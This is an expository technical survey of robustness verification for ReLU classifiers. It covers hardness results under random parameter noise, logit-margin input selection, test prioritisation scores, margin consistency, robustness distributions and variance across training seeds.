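Hard instances could still depend on exact coincidences between weights, which a little random noise would destroy. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) tests this idea using smoothed analysis. In this approach, an adversary picks the worst possible network, random noise then changes its parameters, and the running time is averaged over the noise. Smoothed analysis has helped explain why the simplex method is fast in practice despite its poor worst-case running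 time.

Soltanalian's model adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight and bias, clips the result to the range from −2 to 2, and rounds it to a fixed number of binary digits. The theorem concerns noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, and original weights between −1 and 1. If a sound and complete verifier had polynomial expected running time for every original network at this noise level, then every problem in NP would have a polynomial-time randomised algorithm with a small chance of error. Complexity theorists consider this very unlikely. The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer in which each hidden neuron has at most three inputs.

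The earlier formula network would not be enough for this proof, because its maximum output can differ by as little as 1 between a satisfiable formula and an unsatisfiable one, and noise in thousands of weights could easily add up to more than that. Soltanalian instead uses formulas that either are satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses violated by every assignment. Telling these two kinds apart is still NP-hard.

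His network has four ReLUs per clause, and its maximum output is one third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment satisfies. With $m$ clauses, the maximum is $m/3$ if the formula is satisfiable and at most $0.3m$ if no assignment satisfies more than 90% of the clauses. A threshold halfway between these values is at least $m/60$ from the maximum in either case. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to $m$, but at this noise level it is smaller than $m/60$ with probability at least $1 - e^{-m/8}$, so the verifier's answer for the noisy network is almost always correct for the formula.

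A numerical experiment illustrates why the gap has to grow. Soltanalian joined up to 128 copies of a small network and measured the noise level at which a guarantee of the original answer failed half the time. As the number of copies grew, that level stayed at about 0.0011 when every copy contributed to the gap, but fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 when only one did.

The noise in the theorem is small, about 0.05 percent of the largest original weight, and stronger noise might make the networks easier to verify. The input region and the output threshold receive no noise. The theorem does not rule out fast verification for networks with few inputs, few unstable neurons, a special architecture or large margins produced by training. An adversary's network with noise added is still very different from one trained on photographs, and Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained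 networks are hard to verify.

The objection is therefore correct that the theorems leave open the possibility that a quickly computed sign of weakness could work very well on a particular trained network. But its success has to be measured on that network or proved from one of the network's properties.

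## Choosing inputs by the gap between the top two outputs

An input's logit margin, the gap between the network's two largest outputs, takes only one run to compute, so it is an obvious candidate for a quick sign of weakness. In 2018 Feng and colleagues used it to choose the reference inputs for a verifier. They argued that an input with a very small margin probably has a counterexample nearby, and as far as they knew, nobody had selected inputs this way before. The method aims to find counterexamples sooner by changing which inputs the verifier checks. It doesn't speed up the proof for any given input.

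### The 2018 method

The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the logit margins of 1,000 random inputs and keep the smallest as a threshold.
2. Draw more random inputs until one has a margin below the threshold. After too many failures in a row, raise the threshold by 10 percent and continue.
3. Search greedily around the selected input by changing one coordinate at a time by a fixed step. Stop at any counterexample. Otherwise move to a changed input with a smaller margin, or halve the step if there is none.
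4. If the step becomes too small and no counterexample has turned up, run Reluplex on the ball around the selected input.

The threshold is strict: a new random input has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling below it. If the method loosens a threshold after 1,000 failures, it will loosen about half of the thresholds it sets. On networks as small as ACAS Xu, though, a few thousand runs take far less time than one Reluplex query. Random pixels don't form a digit, so for images Feng and colleagues suggest selecting from existing inputs.

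They also tried a looser threshold, the average margin minus one standard deviation. Finding 100 counterexamples then took 5.0 hours on one ACAS Xu network and 8.3 hours on another, compared with 4.1 and 5.9 hours with the minimum as the threshold.

The published pseudocode for the greedy search never resets the flag that records an improvement, so after the first improvement the step would never shrink again. The implementation presumably didn't have this error, because it did pass inputs on to Reluplex.

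### Results with Reluplex

Feng and colleagues tested the method on three randomly chosen ACAS Xu networks and three MNIST networks of their own. The MNIST networks each had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and about 98 percent accuracy. The perturbation sizes ranged from 0.01 to 0.1 for ACAS Xu and were 2, 6 and 12 for MNIST. The paper gives no unit for the MNIST sizes, which are probably brightness steps out of 255. They limited Reluplex to 20 minutes per ACAS Xu query and 60 minutes per MNIST query.

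For every network and perturbation size, they ran four modes for 24 hours each, repeated every run three times and averaged the results. The table gives the average rate of finding counterexamples on ACAS Xu, and the full results for the first MNIST network at size 2:

| Mode | ACAS Xu: average rate | MNIST: runs | MNIST: counterexamples | Found by greedy search | MNIST: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
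| Random inputs | 23.73% | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Random inputs, greedy search | 25.14% | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Selected inputs | 91.90% | 94 | 91 | 0 | 96.81% |
| Selected inputs, greedy search | 96.47% | 207 | 201 | 120 | 97.10% |

On ACAS Xu, selection with greedy search found 50 counterexamples between 9.8 and 194.2 times as fast as random inputs did. On the first network at size 0.01, it took just under two hours instead of almost 40.

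The greedy search helped mainly when combined with selection. On selected ACAS Xu inputs, it raised the number of counterexamples found in 24 hours by 38 to 777 percent. On random inputs, the effect ranged from a 29 percent fall to an 83 percent rise, but most of the counts were so small that chance could explain the differences.

### Queries that ran out of time

The reported rates apparently leave out queries that timed out. On the second ACAS Xu network at size 0.075, the random mode took 31,644 minutes to find 50 counterexamples in 475 runs. This averages 67 minutes per run, although each run was limited to 20. The MNIST results list six random runs in 24 hours, but at least 24 would fit with a limit of 60 minutes per query.

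If so, the 96.47 percent is a share of the queries that Reluplex or the greedy search settled, and the other settled queries were presumably proofs. One can then calculate how many proofs each mode completed. At size 0.01, with 24 hours for each of the three ACAS Xu networks, random inputs led to 75 counterexamples and 521 proofs. Selected inputs with greedy search led to 1,674 counterexamples but only 98 proofs.

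The experiment therefore measures failures found per hour, not proofs completed. Choosing the order of inputs is of little use to someone who has to check every image in a fixed test set, because a verifier needs about the same total time in any order. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* addresses that task by trying to minimize the total time needed to determine whether the network is robust within the ball around every input.

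### Does a small gap mean a nearby failure?

Feng and colleagues support their method by proving that every ReLU network is a continuous function. This means that for any tolerance, there is some distance from an input within which the outputs change by less than that tolerance. So whether the top class leads by 0.01 or by 5, some ball around the input must be robust.

Continuity guarantees that a small enough change to the input has little effect on the margin, but it doesn't determine how small the change must be or imply that a counterexample is close. A continuous margin can stay at 0.01 across a perturbation ball, or fall from 5 to zero in a tiny step. In the two-neuron network, the inputs (0, 0) and (−5, 0) both have a logit margin of 2.5, but their robustness radii are 1.25 and 3.75. Using the margin to rank inputs by robustness requires a further condition on how fast the margin falls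 around each input.

The intuition may still be right for many trained networks. In a preliminary test, Feng and colleagues ran Reluplex on 100 random inputs to one ACAS Xu network, at five perturbation sizes. At every size, it tended to find counterexamples where the margin was small. The main results also support the intuition, since selected inputs produced far more counterexamples than random ones.

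However, many of these counterexamples may be uninformative. The earlier classifier of single numbers, for example, switches class at 0.6946. Among 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 1, the one with the smallest margin lies on average about 0.0005 from the switch. Any input that passes this threshold is at least as close, so with $\epsilon = 0.01$ it is practically certain to have a counterexample. Fifty such counterexamples would only show that the classifier has a boundary, which every useful classifier must have.

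ACAS Xu networks have to switch from one piece of advice to another somewhere in their input space, and both may be acceptable for an aircraft at that boundary. Feng and colleagues describe the MNIST images with the smallest margins as hard to recognise, even for people, so a change in the network's output on one of these images isn't necessarily a mistake.

The best defense of this method is that most real networks have counterexamples, so verification usually ends by finding one, and finding it early is useful. A developer who wants to retrain a network on its failures would rather have 50 of them after two hours than after 40 hours. This argument is good when the candidates are inputs the network will actually receive, such as pictures from its own camera. It is weaker for points drawn at random from the whole input space, where the method can keep selecting points near decision boundaries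 that nobody wants to move.

### Stronger attacks and faster verifiers

Feng and colleagues also combined input selection with four attacks on the MNIST networks, using 1,000 inputs for each setting. Selection raised the success rate by a factor of 3.2 on average, but much of this increase came from a few weak attacks. When the DeepFool attack was limited to one step, selection raised its success rate from 5.5 to 56.1 percent. With three steps, the rate rose only from 90.3 to 93.4 percent. Across all 21 settings, the median improvement was a factor of 2.3, and the average success rate rose from 38 to 70 percent.

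Selection helps less as the attack gets stronger, and many verifiers since Reluplex begin with an attack or, like *PEREGRiNN* (2020), with random sampling. Proofs have also become much faster. The 2018 speedups are therefore weak evidence of how much time selection would save with a modern verifier.

*Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (2020) ranks the rival classes for a single input, as the method of Guo and colleagues does. It doesn't change which inputs are chosen, so it doesn't steer the verifier towards uninformative failures.

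### Ranking test inputs by their outputs

Scores based on a network's outputs are widely used in software testing. A tester can't know whether the network classified a new input correctly until someone labels it, and this human labour is expensive. Test prioritisation ranks unlabelled inputs so that the misclassified ones come early. A failure here means that the network misclassifies the input itself, whereas a robustness failure means that its answer changes at a nearby input.

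Most of these scores use probabilities, which the softmax function computes from the logits:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}.$$

*Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) ranks inputs by the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019) is also based on the idea that inputs with uncertain predictions are more likely to reveal errors. *DeepGini* (2019) uses the score $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely.

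The gap between the two largest probabilities is another such score, but it can rank inputs differently from the logit margin. For example, if there are ten classes, the top class's logit is 1 above the runner-up's, and the other eight classes tie with the runner-up, then the top two probabilities are 0.23 and 0.09. If the other eight have very low logits instead, the top two probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. The probability gap is about 0.15 in the first case and 0.46 in the second, although the logit margin is 1 in both.

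Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, compared these scores on four datasets, with 100 training runs for each. They measured the average percentage of faults detected, which is about 50 for a random order and higher if misclassified inputs come early. These are some of the results on the ordinary test sets:

| Score | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDB reviews |
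|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between top two probabilities | 98.21 | 86.28 | 70.55 | 73.52 |
| DeepGini | 98.22 | 86.35 | 70.89 | 73.52 |
| One minus the top probability | 98.22 | 86.42 | 70.81 | 73.52 |
| Distance-based surprise | 92.48 | 76.71 | 61.17 | 66.20 |
| Neuron coverage (one variant) | 38.64 | 41.25 | 48.58 | 26.53 |

Distance-based surprise measures how unusual an input's internal activations are compared with those of the training data. Neuron coverage counts how many neurons an input activates strongly. The top three scores rank the film reviews in the same order because, with only two classes, each score depends only on the larger probability. They ranked the MNIST test set in about a second, while distance-based surprise took almost 18 minutes.

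Weiss and Tonella warn against testing such scores on adversarial examples. An attack typically makes the smallest change that flips the class, so the altered input lies just past the boundary and has a small gap. DeepGini scored more than 98 percent on MNIST in earlier experiments with adversarial images, but 87.8 percent with realistic corruptions such as noise and blur.

Selecting likely failures also distorts estimates of how often a network fails. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 selection methods with budgets of 50 to 200 inputs. On an MNIST network with 98.7 percent accuracy, DeepGini's selections contained 51 errors on average and random selections contained one. But the accuracy measured on DeepGini's selections was wrong by 41 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for random ones. The high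 failure rates in the 2018 experiments have the same bias, so they can't be used to estimate the share of ordinary inputs that lack robustness.

Zhang and colleagues also found that distance-based surprise exposed an average of 105 errors across 22 classification settings, compared with 59 for DeepGini. Weiss and Tonella had found the reverse. The studies used different networks and data, and Zhang and colleagues counted errors among at most the first 200 inputs, so the best choice of score probably depends on the task.

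Choosing inputs by a small gap misses errors that a network makes confidently. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* that an input unlike the training data can lie far from any decision boundary and still get the wrong class. Their method adds a score for how unusual the input is for its predicted class, and it ranked errors best in 14 of 18 comparisons with 23 other methods. In *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the top-two gap as half of their score. The other half measures how much the predicted probabilities vary between versions of the network saved during training. *DeepGD* (2023) notes that no score based on the network's outputs is reliable if the network is poorly trained.

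### Ranking inputs by robustness

A score that finds misclassified inputs may not find the inputs where the network is least robust. *RobOT* (2021) selects examples for retraining using a loss-based measure meant to reflect robustness, and it improved robustness more than DeepGini did in every comparison. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that scores computed at a single point may miss inputs with unstable neighbourhoods, so it selects training inputs by how sensitive the predictions are around each one.

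Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, tested whether outputs predict robustness. For each input, they measured the distance between its output vector and that of the nearest input with a different label. They compared this distance with an estimate of the share of the surrounding ball that the network classifies correctly, using 1,000 inputs from each of five image collections. On logarithmic scales, the correlations had absolute values between 0.56 and 0.79. This is good evidence of a link, but the estimate is not a substitute for the robustness radius, because a ball can contain a counterexample close to its centre even if the network classifies almost all of it correctly.

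In the same study, however, the inputs that DeepGini selected were no less robust than random ones. Huang and colleagues explain that DeepGini favours misclassified inputs, which are usually unlike the rest of the data. That doesn't explain why the network is no less robust around them, and the result is hard to reconcile with the success in 2018 of selecting inputs with small gaps.

Huang and colleagues multiply their weakness score by an estimate of how common similar inputs are, so that testing focuses on failures likely to occur in use. On MNIST, the selected inputs came from regions about nine times as dense as those of random inputs. Projected gradient descent found nearby counterexamples for 79 percent of the selected inputs, compared with 42 percent of random inputs. On CIFAR-10, the attack already succeeded near every random input, so selection could make the failures more representative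 but could not increase their number.

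## When a small output gap does and does not signal a nearby failure

Ranking inputs by logit margin puts the least robust ones first only if a smaller margin always goes with a smaller robustness radius. Ngnawé and colleagues named this property margin consistency. Let $m(x)$ be the logit margin at an input $x$ and $r(x)$ its robustness radius. A network is margin-consistent if every two inputs satisfy

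$$r(x_1) \le r(x_2) \;\Leftrightarrow\; m(x_1) \le m(x_2).$$

Only the order matters. Inputs with margins of 1, 5 and 6 could have radii of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.3, for example.

### Margin consistency and thresholds

A quick test for weakness could flag every input whose logit margin is at most some threshold $\lambda$. Ngnawé and colleagues prove that if a network is margin-consistent, then for every $\epsilon$ some $\lambda$ flags all the non-robust inputs in a finite collection and none of the robust ones:

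1. The non-robust inputs are those with a radius of at most $\epsilon$. Take the one with the largest radius and let $\lambda$ be its logit margin.
2. Every other non-robust input has a radius no larger than this, so its margin is at most $\lambda$ and the test flags it.
3. Every robust input has a larger radius, so its margin is above $\lambda$ and the test doesn't flag it.

If every input is robust, the first step of the published proof has nothing to take. The proof doesn't cover this case, but any threshold below the smallest margin works.

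Conversely, if a correct threshold exists for every $\epsilon$, the network is margin-consistent. Suppose it is not, so some input $x_1$ has a larger radius than another input $x_2$ but not a larger margin. If $\epsilon$ equals the radius of $x_2$, then $x_2$ is non-robust and $x_1$ is robust. Any threshold that flags $x_2$ also flags $x_1$, so no threshold is correct for this $\epsilon$.

This argument does not cover inputs with equal radii but different margins. Such a pair violates the definition, yet a threshold can still label both inputs correctly, since they are always either both robust or both non-robust. The converse therefore needs a slightly weaker definition that allows any order among inputs with the same radius.

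### A larger margin with a smaller radius

A network with a single ReLU can violate margin consistency. Let class B have a constant logit of 0 and class A the logit

$$g(x) = 10x - \mathrm{ReLU}(11x - 5).$$

The ReLU outputs zero when $x$ is below $5/11$, so $g(x) = 10x$ there and $g(x) = 5 - x$ above that point. Class A therefore has the higher output for every $x$ between 0 and 5, but its lead grows with slope 10 from the boundary at $x = 0$ and shrinks with slope 1 towards the boundary at $x = 5$.

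| Input | Logit margin | Nearest boundary | Robustness radius | Robust at $\epsilon = 0.5$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | No |
| 5/11 | 4.55 | 0 | 0.45 | No |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | Yes |

At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the ball around 0.2 runs from −0.3 to 0.7 and includes negative numbers, which belong to class B. The ball around 4 runs from 3.5 to 4.5, where class A leads by at least 0.5. So 0.2 fails even though it has the larger margin, and a user who checked small margins first would start with 4, which is robust. Even 5/11, which has the largest margin of any input in class A, isn't robust. The inputs 1 and 4 illustrate the gap in the converse, because they have the same radius but different margins.

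### Why a Lipschitz bound does not repair the order

The margin of this network never changes by more than 10 per unit of input, so its Lipschitz constant is 10 and every input has a certified radius of $m(x)/10$. This radius is exact for the input 0.2, but for the input 4 it is 0.1, a tenth of the true radius. The bound is correct in both cases, but ranking inputs by it gives the same order as ranking them by margin, because every margin is divided by the same number.

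Ngnawé and colleagues make the same point in general. A Lipschitz constant $L$ guarantees only that $m(x) \le L\,r(x)$. This bound limits how large a weak input's margin can be, but a more robust input can still have a smaller margin.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses this one-sided limit to detect attacks. An attacker with a limited perturbation can't push an input far past the decision boundary, so the adversarial example must have a small margin. Ordinary inputs can have small margins too, so a small margin alone doesn't prove an attack.

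Getting the order right also requires a lower limit on how fast the margin falls. Suppose that on the way to the nearest boundary it falls at an average rate between $a$ and $b$. Then

$$\frac{m(x)}{b} \le r(x) \le \frac{m(x)}{a},$$

and the order is correct for any two inputs whose margins differ by more than a factor of $b/a$. In the one-neuron network $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 10, so only a tenfold difference in margins settles which input is more robust. The margins at 0.2 and 4 differ by a factor of two.

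Ngnawé and colleagues suspect that margin consistency arises when $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal. In their account, the layers before the last turn an image into a list of features and stretch distances by about the same factor everywhere, at least in the directions that lead to a boundary. The last layer is linear, so the distance to a boundary in feature space is a difference between two logits divided by the length of a weight vector.

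Using a separate Lipschitz constant for the region around each input can also help. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) derives a robustness radius from the margin divided by this local constant. Around the input 4, the margin changes by only 1 per unit, which gives the correct radius of 1. However, local constants, like the global one, are hard to compute exactly.

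*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence* (2026) instead looks at how much a particular alteration to the input changes the logits. The alteration can flip the class only if the logit margin is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the Euclidean length of the logit change. Moving the input 4 by 0.5 changes class A's logit by 0.5, and $\sqrt{2} \times 0.5$ is about 0.71, less than the margin of 1, so the class stays the same. Moving the input 0.2 down by 0.5 changes the logit by 5, which is enough to allow a flip. Applying this rule to a whole ball, though, requires a bound on the logit change over the ball, which a verifier computes.

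### Evidence from CIFAR and ImageNet

The theorem doesn't establish whether real networks are margin-consistent. Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 adversarially trained image classifiers on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Without adversarial training, a network may be vulnerable at every image, leaving no robust images to separate from vulnerable ones.

They estimated each radius with FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the class, and put no limit on the size of the change. They then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the order of the radii with that of the logit margins. The correlation is 1 if the orders agree on every pair of images and −1 if they disagree on every pair. If there are no ties, a value of 0.75 means that the orders agree on 87.5 percent of pairs.

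They also measured how many robust images a threshold flags by mistake if it is high enough to catch 95 percent of the non-robust ones. The table includes their additional tests with Euclidean perturbations and on 1,000 ImageNet images:

| Networks | $\epsilon$ | Rank correlation | Robust images flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 17 networks | 8/255 | 0.68–0.82 | 13–33% |
| CIFAR-10, trained by Ding and colleagues | 8/255 | 0.28 | 83% |
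| CIFAR-10, trained by Xu and colleagues | 8/255 | 0.43 | 83% |
| CIFAR-100, 13 networks | 8/255 | 0.74–0.85 | 12–30% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean, 10 networks | 0.5 | 0.66–0.80 | 6–22% |
| ImageNet, 5 networks | 4/255 | 0.63–0.78 | 25–36% |

For most of these networks, the logit margin is a good guide to which images to check first, but it is less suitable for deciding which to skip. If half of 10,000 images were non-robust, a threshold with a 5 percent false-negative rate and a 13 percent false-positive rate would miss 250 non-robust images and flag about 650 robust ones.

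The false-positive rate also reveals problems that an overall score can hide. A common score for such tests is the probability that a random non-robust input has a smaller margin than a random robust one. For the one-neuron network at $\epsilon = 0.5$, with inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 5, this probability is 75 percent, which seems fairly good, but a threshold high enough to catch 95 percent of the non-robust inputs also flags every robust one.

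The two exceptions were trained with methods that try to enlarge the robustness radii directly. This can't fully explain their low correlations, because a network that Ding and colleagues trained with such a method for Euclidean perturbations reached a rank correlation of 0.66. Low accuracy under attack doesn't explain them either, because the network by Xu and colleagues had the third-highest accuracy under attack of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks. Dividing the logit differences by the lengths of the weight vectors, which gives the exact distance in feature space, raised the exceptions' correlations only to 0.32 and 0.45.

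For these networks, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small second network to predict the radius from the features. They used 5,000 training images, whose radii they estimated by attacking them, and held out 1,000 of these for validation. Ranking images by the predicted radius, or "pseudo-margin", raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.57 for one network and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other, and cut the false-positive rates to 51 and 33 percent. The features therefore contained information about robustness that the logit margin did not. Training the second network requires attacking thousands of images, so the method is worthwhile only if there are many more images to rank.

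*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Ye et al., 2025) later used the logit margin to rank training images and choose which ones to attack. Ranking mistakes matter less in training, because a badly chosen image wastes some effort but doesn't lead to a false claim of robustness.

### Radii from attacks are upper bounds

FAB is an attack and can miss closer counterexamples, so its distances are only upper bounds on the robustness radii. Some images that Ngnawé and colleagues counted as robust could therefore be fragile. If FAB overestimates some radii more than others, the measured rank correlation is also wrong.

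They checked the distances against AutoAttack. The share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated radius above 8/255 differed from the accuracy under AutoAttack by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100. This is good evidence that FAB wasn't unusually weak, but it only compares attacks with other attacks. Exact optimisation can find worse points than an attack does. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) reports markedly tighter upper bounds on the worst-case margin than projected gradient descent gave on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

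Ngnawé and colleagues say that their test provides no certificates, and suggest using it to choose which inputs to verify formally. They evaluated it only on images like those in the training data. They leave open whether an adversary who knows the threshold could construct inputs with large margins and small radii.

### Estimating robust accuracy from a small subset

Margin consistency can also help estimate robust accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly even under attack, with fewer attacked images. Ngnawé and colleagues attack a few hundred random images and choose the threshold $\lambda$ that best reproduces the robust accuracy on this subset. They then estimate robust accuracy on the whole test set by counting the correctly classified images with margins above $\lambda$.

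With 300 attacked images, the estimate was on average within two percentage points of the accuracy under AutoAttack for most networks. It was poor for the two networks with weak margin consistency.

The gain over simply counting the robust images in a random sample may be small. If the robust accuracy is 50 percent, the estimate from 300 random images is off by about 2.3 points on average. Counting does not require margin consistency and has no systematic error.

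Margins can make the estimate more precise while keeping the plain count's reliability. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines easily made predictions with a smaller number of checks that take more work. In the simplest version, a user would apply a margin threshold to predict which of the 10,000 images are robust, check 500 random ones, and correct the predicted robust share by the average error on those 500. If the threshold misjudged 10 percent of images, half of them in each direction, the standard error would be 1.4 points, compared with 2.2 for a plain count of the same 500. A poor threshold would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it.

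### What a sample of weak inputs says about the network

Checking only inputs with small margins overstates the overall failure rate, as DeepGini's selections did. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images have small margins, and 60 of those 100 and 9 of the other 900 aren't robust. The true failure rate is 6.9 percent, but a user who checks only the images with small margins sees a rate of 60 percent.

No calculation can correct this, because the unchecked images could not have been selected. The overall failure rate could be anywhere from 6 percent, if none of them fails, to 96 percent, if all of them do. To narrow this range, the user needs either a proof that covers the unchecked images or a sample of them.

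A correction is possible if every image has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The user could check 50 random images from each group and weight the two failure rates by the sizes of the groups. On average this gives

$$0.1 \times 60\% + 0.9 \times 1\% = 6.9\%.$$

It is also more precise than checking 100 images drawn at random from the whole collection, with a standard error of about 1.3 points instead of 2.4. The user can therefore check mostly weak inputs and still get an unbiased estimate, as long as they also check some of the others.

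Machine learning researchers have studied this problem as "active testing", where labelling an input, rather than verifying it, takes the most effort. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier methods that group inputs by the model's confidence and sample at random within each group. Newer methods use previous results to choose each input and give more weight to inputs that were unlikely to be chosen. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* uses an estimator of this kind, which is unbiased and can have lower variance than random sampling.

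Some verification checks end without an answer. Leaving out these undecided inputs would introduce a new bias, because they are often near a decision boundary. A user can instead calculate the failure rate twice, counting the undecided inputs first as robust and then as non-robust, and report the range.

Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that, in most cases, the robustness of MNIST classifiers differs significantly between classes. A sample of inputs with small margins may contain mostly the digits that the network handles worst, so its results may not apply to the other digits.

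### Robustness distributions

A failure rate depends on the chosen $\epsilon$. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the radius of every input in a sample and studied the distribution of the radii. For each input, they searched for the largest $\epsilon$ at which a complete verifier could prove robustness. These values are lower bounds on the radius, unlike the distances found by an attack.

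They applied the method to 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks, using the correctly classified images among the first 100 training and the first 100 test images. With two queries running at a time, each training image took about 12 queries and three and a half hours of processor time on average. Two of the networks show how little the weakest image reveals about the rest:

| Network | Smallest radius | Mean radius | Robust at 0.012 | Robust at 0.04 |
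|---|---|---|---|---|
| net | 0.013 | 0.042 | 100% | 49% |
| relu_4_1024 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 93% | 66% |

These figures are for training images. The first network's weakest image is more robust than the second's, but the second network is more robust on average. Which is better depends on the perturbations the user expects, and testing at only one of the two values of $\epsilon$ would not show this.

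For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. This contradicts *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which reported that the radii of correctly classified inputs often follow a normal distribution. With at most 100 images per network, the test could easily miss departures from either distribution, especially among the few weakest images. For most of the adversarially trained networks, the radii did not fit a log-normal distribution, so it isn't safe to assume one for a new network.

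Liu and colleagues also found that misclassified inputs have much smaller radii than correctly classified ones. On one small MNIST network, the average radius was 0.0056 for misclassified images and 0.0227 for correctly classified ones, based on ten images of each kind and a fast incomplete verifier. A distribution that covers only correctly classified images therefore leaves out many of the inputs with the smallest radii.

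The robustness distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly. For five networks, Bosman and colleagues also compared the first 100 training images with 400 others, and again found no significant difference. A modest random sample can therefore describe a network's typical robustness fairly well.

In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues summarise the distribution by a low quantile, such as the radius that 95 percent of inputs reach or exceed. Their "robustness margin" is a distance in the input space, not a difference between logits. To tell reliably which of two networks was more robust, they needed about 100 inputs if they assumed a log-normal distribution and at least 200 if they assumed no particular shape.

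The smallest radius in a random sample can provide a guarantee about the whole collection. The chance that 59 random inputs all avoid the weakest 5 percent is $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5 percent. So with 95 percent confidence, at least 95 percent of all inputs have a radius no smaller than the smallest in the sample. The argument still works with proved lower bounds in place of exact radii, but it fails with distances found by an attack or if the user selected the 59 inputs by their logit margins.

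Inputs that are weak for one network may not be weak for another. Between pairs of the 12 MNIST networks, the average rank correlation of the radii was 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images. For one pair it was 0.13, so knowing which images were weak for one network barely helped predict which were weak for the other.

The method is also limited by which queries the verifier can resolve. For a fully connected CIFAR-10 network trained with projected gradient descent, the verifier could not resolve any query for 62 percent of the test images. Bosman and colleagues chose not to add images just because they were easier to verify, since this would have biased the distribution towards them.

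### Variation between training seeds

Even networks with the same architecture and training data can differ greatly in certified robustness. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed, which determines the random choices in training. They trained each network to 99.4 percent test accuracy, then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images with a limit of five minutes per image. They repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in images of Mars's surface.

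| Dataset | $\epsilon$ | Mean share proved robust | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The standard deviation in test accuracy was only 0.057 points for the MNIST networks and 0.198 for the Mars networks, so accuracy was almost no help in detecting these differences.

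The MNIST figures are so large partly because many of the radii lie close to the tested values of $\epsilon$. The mean share falls by about 59 points between 0.006 and 0.008, or about 30 points per 0.001. A standard deviation of 29 points therefore corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.001 in the radii, about a seventh of their typical size, which is still substantial but much less dramatic. An image also counts as not proved if the verifier ran out of time on it, so some of the variation may reflect how easy the networks were to verify.

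Le and Cao compare these deviations with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The largest improvements ranged from 2 to 10 points, less than the highest standard deviation on either dataset. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Le and Cao used ordinary training, and methods designed for certification may vary less between seeds. But the comparison is still a good reason to repeat such experiments with several seeds.

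They also split the 100 images into halves and asked whether the networks that did best on one half did best on the other. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.97 at every $\epsilon$, so 50 images were enough to identify the more robust networks. On the Mars images it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. The Mars networks differed less from each other, so chance had more influence on their ranking.

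## Proving that some inputs need no separate check

A large logit margin is a sign that an input is robust. It becomes a guarantee if a proof about the whole network shows that every input with a margin above some threshold is robust. We can then skip verifying any input whose margin is above that threshold, which takes one ordinary run of the network to check.

### A margin threshold that holds for every input

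Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define such a threshold for one class at a time. Let $m_c(x)$ be the lead of class $c$ over its strongest rival at $x$. The network is $\delta$-globally robust for class $c$ if

$$m_c(x) \ge \delta \;\Rightarrow\; m_c(x') > 0 \qquad \text{for all } x, x' \text{ with } \|x - x'\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The minimal globally robust bound is the smallest $\delta$ such that every input of class $c$ with a margin of at least $\delta$ is robust. The user can skip the local check for these inputs. An input with a smaller margin may still be robust, but it needs a local check. A useful classifier can meet this robustness condition because inputs close to a decision boundary have small margins and are exempt.

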